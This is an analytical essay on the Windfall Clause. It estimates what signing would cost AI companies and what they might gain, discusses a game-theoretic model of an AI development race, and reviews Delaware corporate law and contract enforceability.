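Some evidence suggests that the cost of running models is falling quickly. NVIDIA reports that four companies that run AI models for customers, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, cut costs by up to tenfold by using open-source models on its Blackwell chips. It also promises up to another tenfold reduction from Rubin, its next generation of chips. These are best-case figures from the company selling the chips. Lower costs also lead to lower prices only if companies compete, which they probably will with open models, because several companies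 can offer the same model and customers can switch to the cheapest.

That kind of competition is good for users, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the whole industry's profits. The companies in Nvidia's example all run their open models on Nvidia's chips. If cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it, profit may move from the developers to the chip designer. A Windfall Clause signed only by developers would then collect less as AI became more widely used.

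Share prices are another rough guide to what developers might earn. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, less than one year's profit at the windfall threshold. A company that earned $1.28 trillion every year would keep about $1 trillion after US corporate tax at 21%. At a discount rate of 10%, which O'Keefe and colleagues use for internet software companies, those after-tax profits would be worth about $10 trillion when they began and $6.3 trillion five years earlier.

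If investors had thought Anthropic had much more than a 16% chance of reaching that level within five years, they should have been willing to pay more than $1 trillion, even if they expected it to be worthless otherwise. They presumably expected it to be worth something otherwise, which lowers the implied chance. The 16% limit is loose because investors may have expected new share issues to dilute their stakes, and it would rise to about 26% if the profits were ten years away.

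## What signing would cost a company and whether it would gain

The expected cost of signing the Windfall Clause depends on how likely a windfall is and how far away.

### The 2020 estimate

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what signing would cost a company in 2019. They started from their $5 trillion example, in which a company would owe $488.12 billion a year, in 2010 dollars, forever from 2060. They gave the company a 1% chance of reaching such profits, which they considered optimistic, and a 99% chance of never owing anything.

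Money that distant is worth little to an investor today. O'Keefe and colleagues discount it at 10% a year, roughly the return that internet software companies have to offer investors, by multiplying each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting. The first payment, 41 years away, shrinks to $6.5 billion. All the payments together are worth $64.9 billion today, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. That is about 1.6 times the $414 million, in the same dollars, that Gilead Sciences gave in 2015 as the year's largest corporate cash donor.

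The multiplication by 0.9 is a mistake. At 10% a year, $1 today grows to $1.10, so a dollar due in a year is worth 1 ÷ 1.1, or 90.9 cents, not 90. The difference compounds, so a dollar due in 41 years is worth 2.0 cents by the standard method and 1.3 cents by the report's. Dividing by 1.1 for each year values all the payments at $108 billion and puts the expected cost at about $1.08 billion, 2.6 times Gilead's gift.

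Inflation affects the expected cost more than this slip does. A company's cost of capital normally includes compensation for inflation, but the payments are in 2010 dollars, which already exclude it. If prices rise by 2% a year, the inflation-adjusted discount rate is about 7.8%, and the expected cost is $3 billion.

However, the comparison with Gilead makes signing look more expensive than it is. Gilead gave $414 million in a single year, while $1.08 billion is the total cost of the promise. Spread evenly over all future years, that cost is equivalent to about $108 million a year, or about a quarter of what Gilead gave. Signing would have been cheap for a technology giant in 2019 on any of these figures.

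### The cost in 2026

The estimate is so low mainly because 2060 was so far away, and forecasts have since moved much earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. A company could automate coding years before it earns windfall profits, or without ever earning them, but a company deciding whether to sign today can't safely assume that it has until 2060.

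The next table gives the expected cost for a company that would earn 2% of GWP if it succeeded. At today's GWP it would owe $268 billion a year. The calculation uses the standard method and the same 10% discount rate, and it assumes that the payments never stop.

| First payment | 1% chance | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | $1.2 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| 2046 | $4 billion | $22 billion | $44 billion |
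| 2036 | $11 billion | $57 billion | $114 billion |
| 2031 | $18 billion | $92 billion | $183 billion |

The cost of signing rises nearly eightyfold for a company that goes from a 1% chance of windfall profits in 2060 to a 5% chance in 2031. The nearer date accounts for a factor of sixteen and the better odds for a factor of five. Even if the odds never improved, the cost would grow by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the Clause a "time-sensitive project".

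The bottom right-hand corner probably overstates the cost of signing, at least for now. A 10% chance of such profits by 2031 would on its own make a company worth about $1.4 trillion, well above Anthropic's valuation of close to $1 trillion. A 5% chance fits that valuation better. At 5%, signing would have cost Anthropic's shareholders up to $92 billion before any tax relief, or about 9% of the value of their shares.

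That percentage is in some ways more informative than the dollar figure. A company with profits of 2% of GWP owes about a tenth of them, so however likely the windfall becomes, signing can't cost shareholders much more than a tenth of the value they place on the company. A tenth is a lot to give away, but companies sometimes consider gifts of this order. Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund would cost its other shareholders about half as much.

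### What a company might get in return

O'Keefe and colleagues think signing could pay for itself through goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments seize or heavily tax the company.

The evidence on goodwill is mixed. *The Windfall Clause* cites reviews which found that companies with good social records tend to perform better financially and carry less market risk. But profitable companies can also afford more good works, and the research describes a "virtuous cycle" in which profit and good works reinforce each other, so it is hard to tell how much a company gains by giving. The paper also cites David Vogel, who concluded that social responsibility makes business sense for some companies, namely those that build their brand on it and those so visible that activists are likely to target them. The big AI companies plausibly belong to the second group.

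Signing might help a company recruit. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study by Nyborg and Zhang, which found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Another study found that executives in alcohol, gambling and tobacco earned about 30% more than other executives. AI researchers are scarce, expensive and often selective about what they work on, as staff protests at Google and Microsoft had shown by 2020.

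Suppose an AI company employs 2,000 specialists at $500,000 each, a payroll of $1 billion. To recover $108 million a year, the annual equivalent of the corrected 2019 estimate, it would have to be able to pay them about 11% less because it had signed. That is less than a third of the pay gap Nyborg and Zhang found, but their gap is between companies with very different reputations, and one promise about distant profits would probably change a reputation only slightly. At the 2026 cost of $92 billion, or $9.2 billion a year, savings on pay could not cover the cost, which would be about nine times the whole payroll.

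For a company with good prospects, lower political risk is the benefit of signing that could be large enough to matter. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such a company should not assume business as usual would continue if it did not sign, because governments would come under great pressure to take its windfall if many people were losing their jobs. A company that had already promised to share might face less of that pressure, and people abroad who expected payments would have a reason to object if its home government nationalised it. Foreign governments would also have less reason to seize its local operations.

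Suppose the company expects to earn 2% of gross world product, about $2.56 trillion a year, and sees a 30% chance that a government will take everything. Signing would cost it $268 billion a year if it escaped expropriation, so it would break even if signing cut the chance of expropriation to about 22%. That doesn't seem absurd, though nobody has evidence that a charitable promise has an effect of this size. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a private contract can't bind the state, so a government short of money could still tax the company.

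*The Windfall Clause* also argues that timing favors signing. A company gains goodwill as soon as it signs but would pay decades later, if at all, so it would come out ahead even if the gains and costs were equal in size. This advantage shrinks as the payment gets closer.

Belfield, a critic quoted in the 2020 report, worried that signing would amount to claiming that the company might become a colossus, which would invite ridicule from the public and scrutiny from politicians. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that directors who look after their shareholders will be most willing to sign when they think a windfall is unlikely, so a signature should slightly lower expectations of the company's prospects.

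This answers Belfield, but it also means that the companies most likely to owe money are the least likely to sign, which is a worse problem. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a Windfall Clause will have been activated five years after artificial general intelligence arrives at 1%.

### Investors and innovation

At the same price, investors should prefer a company that has not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this could make the more public-spirited company lose the AI race.

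A company that signs the Clause can still raise money by selling its shares at a lower price. For example, a company might be worth $1 trillion without the Clause and $908 billion with it. To raise $50 billion, it would have to sell 4.8% of itself without the Clause and 5.2% with it. The new investors would lose nothing, because the lower price would account for the profits the company might give away. The people who owned shares when the company signed would bear the loss. Their stake would shrink further if the company raised money many times, but the company would be unlikely to run out of capital.

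Paying in shares instead of cash changes little on its own. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that owes $1 billion in shares can spend $1 billion buying back existing ones. Either way, its other shareholders are $1 billion poorer. Giving new investors preferred shares would protect those investors only at the distributor's expense. O'Keefe and colleagues write that if the Clause unavoidably created bad incentives, "it may not be a project worth pursuing".

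*The Windfall Clause* argues that the risk to innovation is smaller, because the Clause covers only profits so unlikely that they make up very little of a company's value today. Sharing them should therefore barely affect its decisions. This argument is weak for the companies the Clause targets. One of the paper's endnotes cites research on how unevenly returns are spread across start-ups, where a few enormous successes can matter more than everything else. In the 2026 example, a 5% chance of earning 2% of GWP from 2031 would be worth about $690 billion after corporate tax, more than two-thirds of the value of a $1 trillion company.

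The better argument in *The Windfall Clause* is that some loss of innovation may be acceptable. The public has paid for much of the basic research and the training of engineers, and it would bear many of the harms if companies developed AI recklessly. A company that expects to keep slightly less of the profits may also be slightly less reckless in pursuing them.

### Can a promise be cheap to give and valuable to receive?

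The Windfall Clause would supposedly do the world a great deal of good at almost no cost to companies, which is suspicious. If the public gains only the money that shareholders lose, the gain and the loss should be about equal.

O'Keefe and colleagues first reply that some benefits, such as reassuring the public and strengthening norms, don't depend on a company ever paying, though these benefits are hard to measure.

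Their other reply is much stronger. Shareholders discount distant losses heavily because they can earn a return elsewhere. It makes less sense to apply the same discount rate to the harm from a lasting concentration of wealth and power, which would be about as bad in 2060 as today. The promise in the 2019 example is worth $1.08 billion at a discount rate of 10% and about $110 billion at 2%.

The money can also be worth more to poor recipients than to the shareholders who give it up. And the public can collect from any signatory that earns a windfall. If ten companies sign and each has an independent 1% chance of a windfall, each gives up very little, but the public has nearly a 10% chance of being paid.

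The objection does hold if the only companies that sign are those with no real prospect of extreme profits. Their promise would cost them little because it would be unlikely ever to pay out.

### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the Clause could make companies develop AI more carefully as well as share money, and whether companies would gain enough from that extra care to sign. They added the Clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

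In that model, several companies race to build transformative AI first. Each has a capability, which is how fast it could go if it ignored safety, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, which would leave every company with nothing. If that level is 0.4, for example, the chance of catastrophe is 60%.

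If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. What the losers get depends on their enmity, the model's term for how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A company with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. With an enmity of 0.5, it considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, so it values that victory at 0.5. With an enmity of 1, it considers the two equally bad.

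Now suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but that would let its rival win by taking more risk. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the rival has to lower its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2 to overtake it. Winning is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to the rival, while losing is worth 0.5 × *s*. The rival prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than 0.4, so 0.4 is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

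Bova and colleagues then have the winner donate a fixed share of the prize. They assume that companies like these donations less than winning the money for themselves, and they call the difference donation enmity. If it is 0.4, a company values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whoever donates it. Because winner and loser care equally about the donated part, they have less left to fight over. The enmity that drives the race falls from *e* to:

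*e* × (1 − pledged share) ÷ (1 − pledged share × donation enmity)

The next table applies this to the same two companies, with an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4. The last two columns show what the race is worth to each company after accounting for the risk of disaster.

| Share of prize pledged | Leader's safety | Worth to leader | Worth to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
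| 10% | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both companies gain from every one of these pledges, even if the winner gives away the entire prize, because they would probably destroy a larger prize but are likely to live to enjoy a smaller one. The leader gains most from a 71% pledge, the smallest that makes it perfectly safe.

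The rates in the 2020 schedule are far below this. A company with profits of 2% of GWP would owe about 10% of them, which in this example raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. Even at 10% of GWP, where the company owes 18%, safety would reach only 0.45. To slow a dangerous race, the Clause would need rates several times higher, but then the argument that signing is cheap would no longer apply, and companies would have to sign because they feared the race.

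### When companies join, and whether they stay

To get everyone to sign, Bova and colleagues propose that the Clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. A company then can't refuse to sign and still benefit while the others make the race safer at their own expense. Each company only has to decide whether it would be better off if everyone signed than if no one did.

The first case is companies that sign early, before they know who is ahead. In the main example, two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. Both would agree to give away the whole prize if their donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. The companies become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. With five companies, the formula gives a limit of about 0.67, so they would sign even if they valued a donated dollar at only 33 cents. At that value, they would rather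 see a rival win the money than give it away themselves, but they would still sign because the race would be so dangerous without the Clause.

Bova and colleagues also argue that an early promise is credible because companies would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead. Their own conditions do not support this for the leader, the company that matters most. In the main example, where both companies pledge the whole prize and donation enmity is 0.4, the Clause is worth 0.6 to the leader. The leader could do better without the Clause if its lead is more than 0.3, which happens in about 72% of cases. In 56% of cases its lead is more than 0.5, so it would be perfectly safe without the Clause and would lose money under a pledge of any size.

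The optimistic result comes largely from comparing an early Clause with a late one that companies negotiate once they know their positions. A late Clause can be weaker because companies can choose the smallest pledge that makes the leader safe. A leader who is narrowly ahead would often agree to such a pledge, but one who is far ahead has no reason to. This fits the 2020 report's warning that companies become less willing to sign as they pull ahead. Keeping a clear leader in the Clause therefore depends on whether someone can enforce the contract.

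The model also assumes one winner and one round, so companies cannot share the market, watch each other's progress or renegotiate. It assumes that more safety always means less speed, although in practice customers may prefer a safer product. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every company equally and that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. All the competitors have to sign, including those in other countries, and a government with its own AI programme may not care about profit. Bova and colleagues leave multiple winners, renegotiation and cross-border agreements to future work. Their results show that companies could have a selfish reason to make a much bigger promise than the 2020 one, if they believe in the danger.

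### If the chief executive controls the money

The model also assumes that all the companies feel the same about where the donations go. Larks criticizes this weak assumption, though not the model itself, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023).

Larks argues that the chief executive of an ordinary company can spend rather little without oversight. Most revenue goes on expenses, and the board oversees dividends and large acquisitions. A founder might own 10% of the shares, and a hired manager far less. If the company signs a Windfall Clause and its management decides which causes to support, the chief executive gains control of a huge sum. The money couldn't be spent on personal luxuries, but many very rich people care more about politics than luxuries, and Larks writes that for them such a fund is "roughly as good as having the money personally".

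Ben West, a commenter, illustrated the argument with numbers, and Larks agreed with the summary. Without the Clause, a founder who owns 10% of the company gets 10% of the profits. If the Clause takes half the profits, the founder gets 5% to keep and another 50% to give away. A founder who prefers the second arrangement has more reason to win the race with the Clause than without it.

The Clause would also give the losers more to fear. Rival executives probably own shares in the winner, if only through index funds, and the Clause would reduce their gains from those shares. They would also have to watch someone whose politics they may detest give away trillions of dollars. In the 2021 model, this would increase their enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 would reduce the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.33, so the Clause would make the race more dangerous.

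Another commenter objected that the 2020 report proposes to send the money to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks replied that no company was known to have set up such a binding trust, and that management would have a lot of say in its design. Larks also thought oversight by the company's own board wouldn't help much, because many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or have boards full of friends. A board might stop the most blatant abuses but would leave the choice of causes to the chief executive.

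Larks is right about a Clause that lets management decide how to spend the money, but the problem is in how the Clause is drafted, and Larks suggests fixing it by naming the beneficiaries in advance. If every company names the same beneficiaries, the money goes to the same place whichever company wins, so companies have less reason to race.

This remedy makes it harder to persuade companies to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over how the windfall is spent to make them more willing to join. Companies in the 2021 model also join more readily if they like the causes, but the model requires causes that the losers like as much as the winner does. If a company can direct the money to its own favourite causes, it will find the Clause more attractive, but its rivals will also be more determined to beat it.

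## Whether company directors may lawfully sign

Directors who sign the Windfall Clause give away the company's money. They owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which means putting the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide. A shareholder who thinks they have broken either duty can sue them. The state where a company incorporates sets its directors' duties, and more large companies incorporate in Delaware than anywhere else, so for many American AI companies the outcome would depend on Delaware law.

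### What Delaware lets a company give

Section 122(9) of the Delaware Code lets Delaware companies make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes" and sets no limit on the amount. But directors must use that power for the company's good, so they can't justify signing a windfall clause just by saying the world needs the money more than shareholders do. In 1919, a Michigan court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a special dividend after Henry Ford said he would rather use the profits to employ more people and sell cheaper cars.

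Directors can't easily appeal to their shareholders' other investments either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that directors should look after investors who own shares in many companies and lose if one company profits by damaging the economy. That argument would support the Clause, since someone with an index fund might gain more from a smooth transition than from one company's extra profit. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company law disputes, rejected the argument in 2024, but noted that Delaware law allows a company to choose that model for itself.

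Courts give directors wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder can overcome that presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal stake or were grossly negligent in gathering information. The judge doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. A benefit to the company can be intangible or uncertain, so directors can justify a gift by the goodwill it creates.

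Gifts must also be "reasonable". Since *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), Delaware courts have used the federal tax rules on corporate giving as a "helpful guide" to what is reasonable. Those rules include the 10% limit on deductible gifts, which a signatory would exceed once its profit reached nearly 2% of GWP. A larger gift isn't automatically unlawful, but directors would have to justify it more fully.

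### The Occidental museum

The leading case concerns Occidental Petroleum's funding of an art museum. The company's chief executive, Armand Hammer, had said for about twenty years that he would donate his art collection to the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. When he and the museum could not agree on terms, he decided to create his own museum and asked Occidental to pay for it. The company agreed to spend about $50 million on construction, including a parking garage for its own use, and an estimated $35.6 million on an annuity to fund the museum's early years. The total was about 15% of Occidental's pre-tax earnings for 1988.

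Several shareholders sued. Two of them settled, on terms that put Occidental's name on the building and limited its future gifts to Hammer's charities. Others, including California's public pension fund, objected that the settlement was worth too little. In *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), the Court of Chancery reluctantly approved it, calling it "meager" and suggesting that the judge might have voted against the museum if he had been on Occidental's committee. But the court thought the shareholders would probably have lost the case, because eight outside directors had approved the gift after taking legal and tax advice, and its size was reasonable given the company's net worth, income and tax relief. The Supreme Court of Delaware upheld the decision in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991).

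According to O'Keefe and colleagues, one side put the gift at 7% of Occidental's net income and the other at 15% to 17%, and neither court decided which figure was right. If the higher estimate is right, Delaware courts have tolerated a gift about as large, relative to income, as the 16.2% that a signatory would owe on profits of 5% of GWP. However, Occidental was paying for one museum, while the signatory would owe 16.2% every year. The courts were also only reviewing a settlement, so the gift's lawfulness never went to trial.

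O'Keefe and colleagues know of no modern case in which an American court has struck down a company's gift. That is encouraging, but they cite only six challenges. In two of them, both sides wanted the same ruling, and another concerned a baseball team's refusal to play at night rather than a gift.

The same leniency makes it harder to stop a chief executive from directing windfall money to favourite causes, which was Larks's concern. If a company can pay for a museum to house its chief executive's paintings, it can probably pay into a fund for causes the executive likes. Delaware courts have set some limit by doubting the independence of managers who work for a non-profit when the decision involves one of its major donors, but they have not treated a seat on a charity's board as the same kind of problem.

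### Judging the promise on the day of signing

A company with profits of 20% of GWP would owe 34% of them, far more than Occidental gave on any estimate. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead judge the promise by its cost when the directors sign, because that is when they make their decision. This cost allows for the odds of a windfall and the wait before any payment. In their 2019 example, it was $649 million, or about $1.08 billion with standard discounting.

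There is good legal support for judging a windfall clause by the risk it places on the company at signing. Courts defer to directors partly because hindsight makes an unlucky gamble look careless, and directors who expected judges to second-guess them would avoid worthwhile risks. *In re Tyson Foods* (2007) involved benefits that the company had promised to a consultant's wife if she outlived him. The Court of Chancery wrote that even if this promise were a waste of company money, what mattered was the "cost of the risk placed on the company" when it made the contract, not what it later paid.

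The 2020 report also compares the Clause to share options, which let someone buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that he later used to buy 120 million shares at six cents each, or $7.2 million in total. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. When he used the options in 2012 and 2013, the shares were worth over $5.3 billion more than he paid for them. That would be a ridiculous amount for a $100 million company to pay its head, but in 2005 the directors were giving him only what looked like a small chance of making a fortune.

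The analogy holds for timing but is less helpful for showing that the Clause is cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Zuckerberg's options technically had a market value of zero when Facebook issued them, because the purchase price equalled the share price. But such an option is worth something from the start, since the holder gains if the shares rise and need not buy if they fall. It can be worth a lot at a risky start-up with a small chance of enormous success, which is also where a Windfall Clause would cost the most relative to the company's current size. Options also pay someone to work for the company, while the Clause brings only goodwill and perhaps some political protection.

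Huge option grants can also be challenged. In 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled options worth up to about $56 billion that Tesla had granted Elon Musk in 2018, because Musk had too much influence over the board and shareholders had approved the grant on poor information. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the options in December 2025. The main problem was the board's lack of independence, so directors considering the Clause should probably worry about their own conflicts of interest before they worry about being judged in hindsight.

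### When a windfall is no longer a remote chance

O'Keefe and colleagues' argument is strongest when a windfall is improbable, as it was for any one company in 2020. It is much harder to make for Anthropic, which went public on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That valuation is consistent with a 10% chance of earning 2% of gross world product by 2031. At those odds, signing would cost about $183 billion, which is too much for any board to call a small gift.

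The 10% tax guide is of little use here. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If a company has no taxable income, any gift exceeds 10% of that income. A court could more sensibly compare the promise with the profits the company expects, but then the low odds of a windfall would no longer help justify the promise.

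Suppose a company has a 5% chance of earning 2% of GWP in a future year and otherwise breaks even. At today's GWP, its expected profit is $128 billion and its expected payment is $13.4 billion, or 10.5% of that profit. If the chance falls to 1%, both sums fall by four-fifths, but the expected payment is still 10.5% of expected profit. The share is lower only if the company would also make a profit without a windfall. If it would otherwise earn $50 billion, for example, the share is 7.6%.

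This gives directors a defence even if a windfall is likely. A tenth of expected profit is close to the guide taken from tax law and below the higher estimate of Occidental's gift. The defence weakens if directors expect larger profits, since a company earning 10% of gross world product would owe 18.1% of its profit.

Directors would also need a benefit to match the cost. If signing costs $1 billion, a general hope of goodwill is probably enough. If it costs $183 billion, they would probably have to rely on a reduction in political risk, and a careful board would have advisers estimate that reduction before signing. The company would also have trouble telling a court that a windfall is remote while telling investors how transformative its products will be. In its filings, Anthropic anticipates AI with "tremendous and potentially decisive influence", quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises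 to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), and a shareholder's lawyer would certainly bring that up.

A young company can avoid much of this legal risk by asking its shareholders to approve the promise before it signs. If it has a dozen shareholders and they all agree, none of them will have a strong case later, and new investors will know about the promise when they buy in. A listed company can realistically hope only for a majority, which would help but might not defeat a claim that the gift wasted the company's money.

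### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom to sign because their businesses are public benefit corporations. OpenAI's business took this form in October 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, while Alphabet is still an ordinary for-profit corporation. The Delaware Code's section *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Its directors can therefore defend a gift partly by pointing to the good it does for other people.

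Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Sending money to poor countries isn't obviously a way of developing or maintaining AI. Directors could probably better justify such a gift by citing the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, since those people would include anyone who lost a job to Claude. It is less clear whether a court would still apply the reasonableness test to the gift, or how strictly.

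The balancing duty allows directors to sign but doesn't require them to. An earlier version of the same section, Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Someone who would have received windfall money therefore can't sue Anthropic's board for refusing to promise it.

Only shareholders who together own enough of the company can sue over the balancing duty. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to hold at least 2% of its shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and many investment funds could meet it. At an unlisted company worth $1 trillion, shareholders would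 need $20 billion worth of shares.

Shareholders would pay for the Clause, so they seem more likely to sue a board for signing than for refusing. But a charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares and sue the board for neglecting the public. Neither suit would be easy to win, because Delaware law protects a board's informed and disinterested decision about how to balance these interests unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The abstract of a paper on OpenAI, posted on LexBlog, argues that this protection, which the legislature meant for companies that gave up some profit for a public benefit, can also protect a company that started with a mission when it favours profit over that mission.

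Unhappy shareholders would also struggle to replace the directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes for the other seats. At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. If the Foundation were also the distributor, it would appoint the people who decide how much to promise it, and a court might look at the deal more closely. OpenAI could reduce that risk by choosing a different distributor.

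Alphabet or Nvidia could become a public benefit corporation before signing. Delaware made this easier for listed companies in 2020, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025). ABC News says shareholders generally dislike this structure because it gives the board more power, though the software company Veeva Systems converted in 2021, several years after going public.

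### What has changed since 2020

Delaware amended its company law in March 2025, after the Musk ruling and the departure of several well-known companies. The amendments mostly concern deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, so they hardly affect a promise to an independent distributor. They matter more if a controlling founder has a stake in where the money goes. Approval by a committee of disinterested directors is now usually enough to protect such a deal, whereas Delaware courts previously also required a vote of the other shareholders before deferring to the board. Shareholders can also demand fewer internal documents than before, which makes it harder to prove that a board had a conflict of interest.

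Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and other companies have moved there or to Nevada. In 2025, Texas wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies and let them require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, before suing on the company's behalf. Nevada generally holds directors liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. These rules would reduce directors' legal risk if they signed the Clause, but also if they ignored the public altogether.

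The tax rules have become less generous. For tax years that begin after 2025, a company can deduct only the part of its gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income, and the 10% limit still applies. A signatory earning up to 1% of GWP would owe less than 1% of its profit. It couldn't deduct any of that payment if it made no other gifts and its taxable income was close to its reported profit. At 2% of GWP, it could deduct 9% of its income instead of 10%, and would pay about $5.4 billion a year more in tax. The new floor makes signing slightly more expensive, but it would be odd for a court to find a gift unreasonable because it is too small to deduct.

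### Chinese companies

O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively concluded that Chinese law is more welcoming to corporate giving than Delaware law, though they stress that they are not experts in Chinese law. The Company Law they read required companies to "bear social responsibilities", but courts could not enforce this. A revised law, in force since July 2024, goes further. It requires companies to consider employees, consumers and the public interest, and encourages them to take part in public welfare activities. Directors must still act in the company's best interests, so a vast gift could be open to challenge. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have parent companies in the Cayman Islands, where the test for directors resembles Delaware's business judgment rule and may be easier to meet.

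## Whether a court would make the company pay

Suppose a signatory earns profits of 2% of gross world product and owes the distributor $268 billion for the year. It might refuse to pay, or its shareholders might ask a court to forbid the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues think the promise would bind the company and that shareholders would very probably fail to block the payment. They say much less about what the distributor could win if the company defaulted.

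### Why the promise would bind

American courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift. They look for an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something. The easiest way to satisfy them is to give the distributor duties, such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the company's generosity. Those duties would be worth far less than $268 billion, but the two sides of a contract don't have to be equal in value.

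If the distributor promised nothing, it could invoke promissory estoppel. The standard statement of this rule is section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow but don't have to. Under section 90(1), a promise binds if the person who made it should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Under section 90(2), charities don't need to prove that anyone acted on a pledge. In one of the Restatement's examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two, and the donor's estate owes the rest.

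Courts in New York and California are stricter and still require that someone acted on the pledge. In 1890, New York's highest court refused to enforce a pledge to a Baptist church because the donor had died before the church relied on it. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor, or persuading another company to sign, would meet this requirement in both states. They are probably right, though a distributor with staff and programmes would have a better case than one that exists only on paper.

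An 1874 California case suggests another way to make the promise enforceable. If several people pledge money towards a goal that none of them could reach alone, a court can treat each promise as given in exchange for the others. AI companies that signed together might use the same argument, and each might then be able to sue the others for not paying. As competitors, they would have good lawyers and plenty of reason to sue.

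Another risk of relying on promissory estoppel is that a court may award only what the recipient spent because of the promise. If the distributor had spent $50 million on staff and offices, it might get only that amount. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a court would limit the award this way, since courts often enforce such promises in full. They cite a 1902 case in which a California court enforced a $2,000 promise to a Los Angeles transit company that had spent about $1,500. A judge might be less willing to fully enforce a promise five thousand times larger than the recipient's spending, so a real exchange is much safer.

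### If shareholders try to block the payment

A shareholder could sue on the company's behalf and ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for an injunction, an order forbidding the payment. To get a permanent injunction, the shareholder must win the underlying case and show that the company would otherwise suffer irreparable harm and that fairness, on balance, favours the order.

To win the underlying case, the shareholder would have to prove that the directors broke their duties, which is difficult if the business judgment rule protects their decision to sign. Even then, the shareholder would have to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't fairly make good, and losing $268 billion is purely a loss of money. However, in a 1964 case involving the chemical company DuPont, the Court of Chancery wrote that it would block a threatened breach of directors' duties. O'Keefe and colleagues read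 this as a rule that such a breach always counts as irreparable harm, although they found no other Delaware case that mentions the rule.

The shareholder would then have to persuade the court that blocking the payment was fair to the distributor. Delaware judges are very reluctant to take contract rights away from an outsider who has done nothing wrong. In 2012, shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its merger with Kinder Morgan. El Paso had promised not to look for other buyers. The shareholders wanted the court to suspend that promise but hold Kinder Morgan to the deal if nobody offered more. The judge thought the shareholders would probably win at trial and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but refused because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to those terms.

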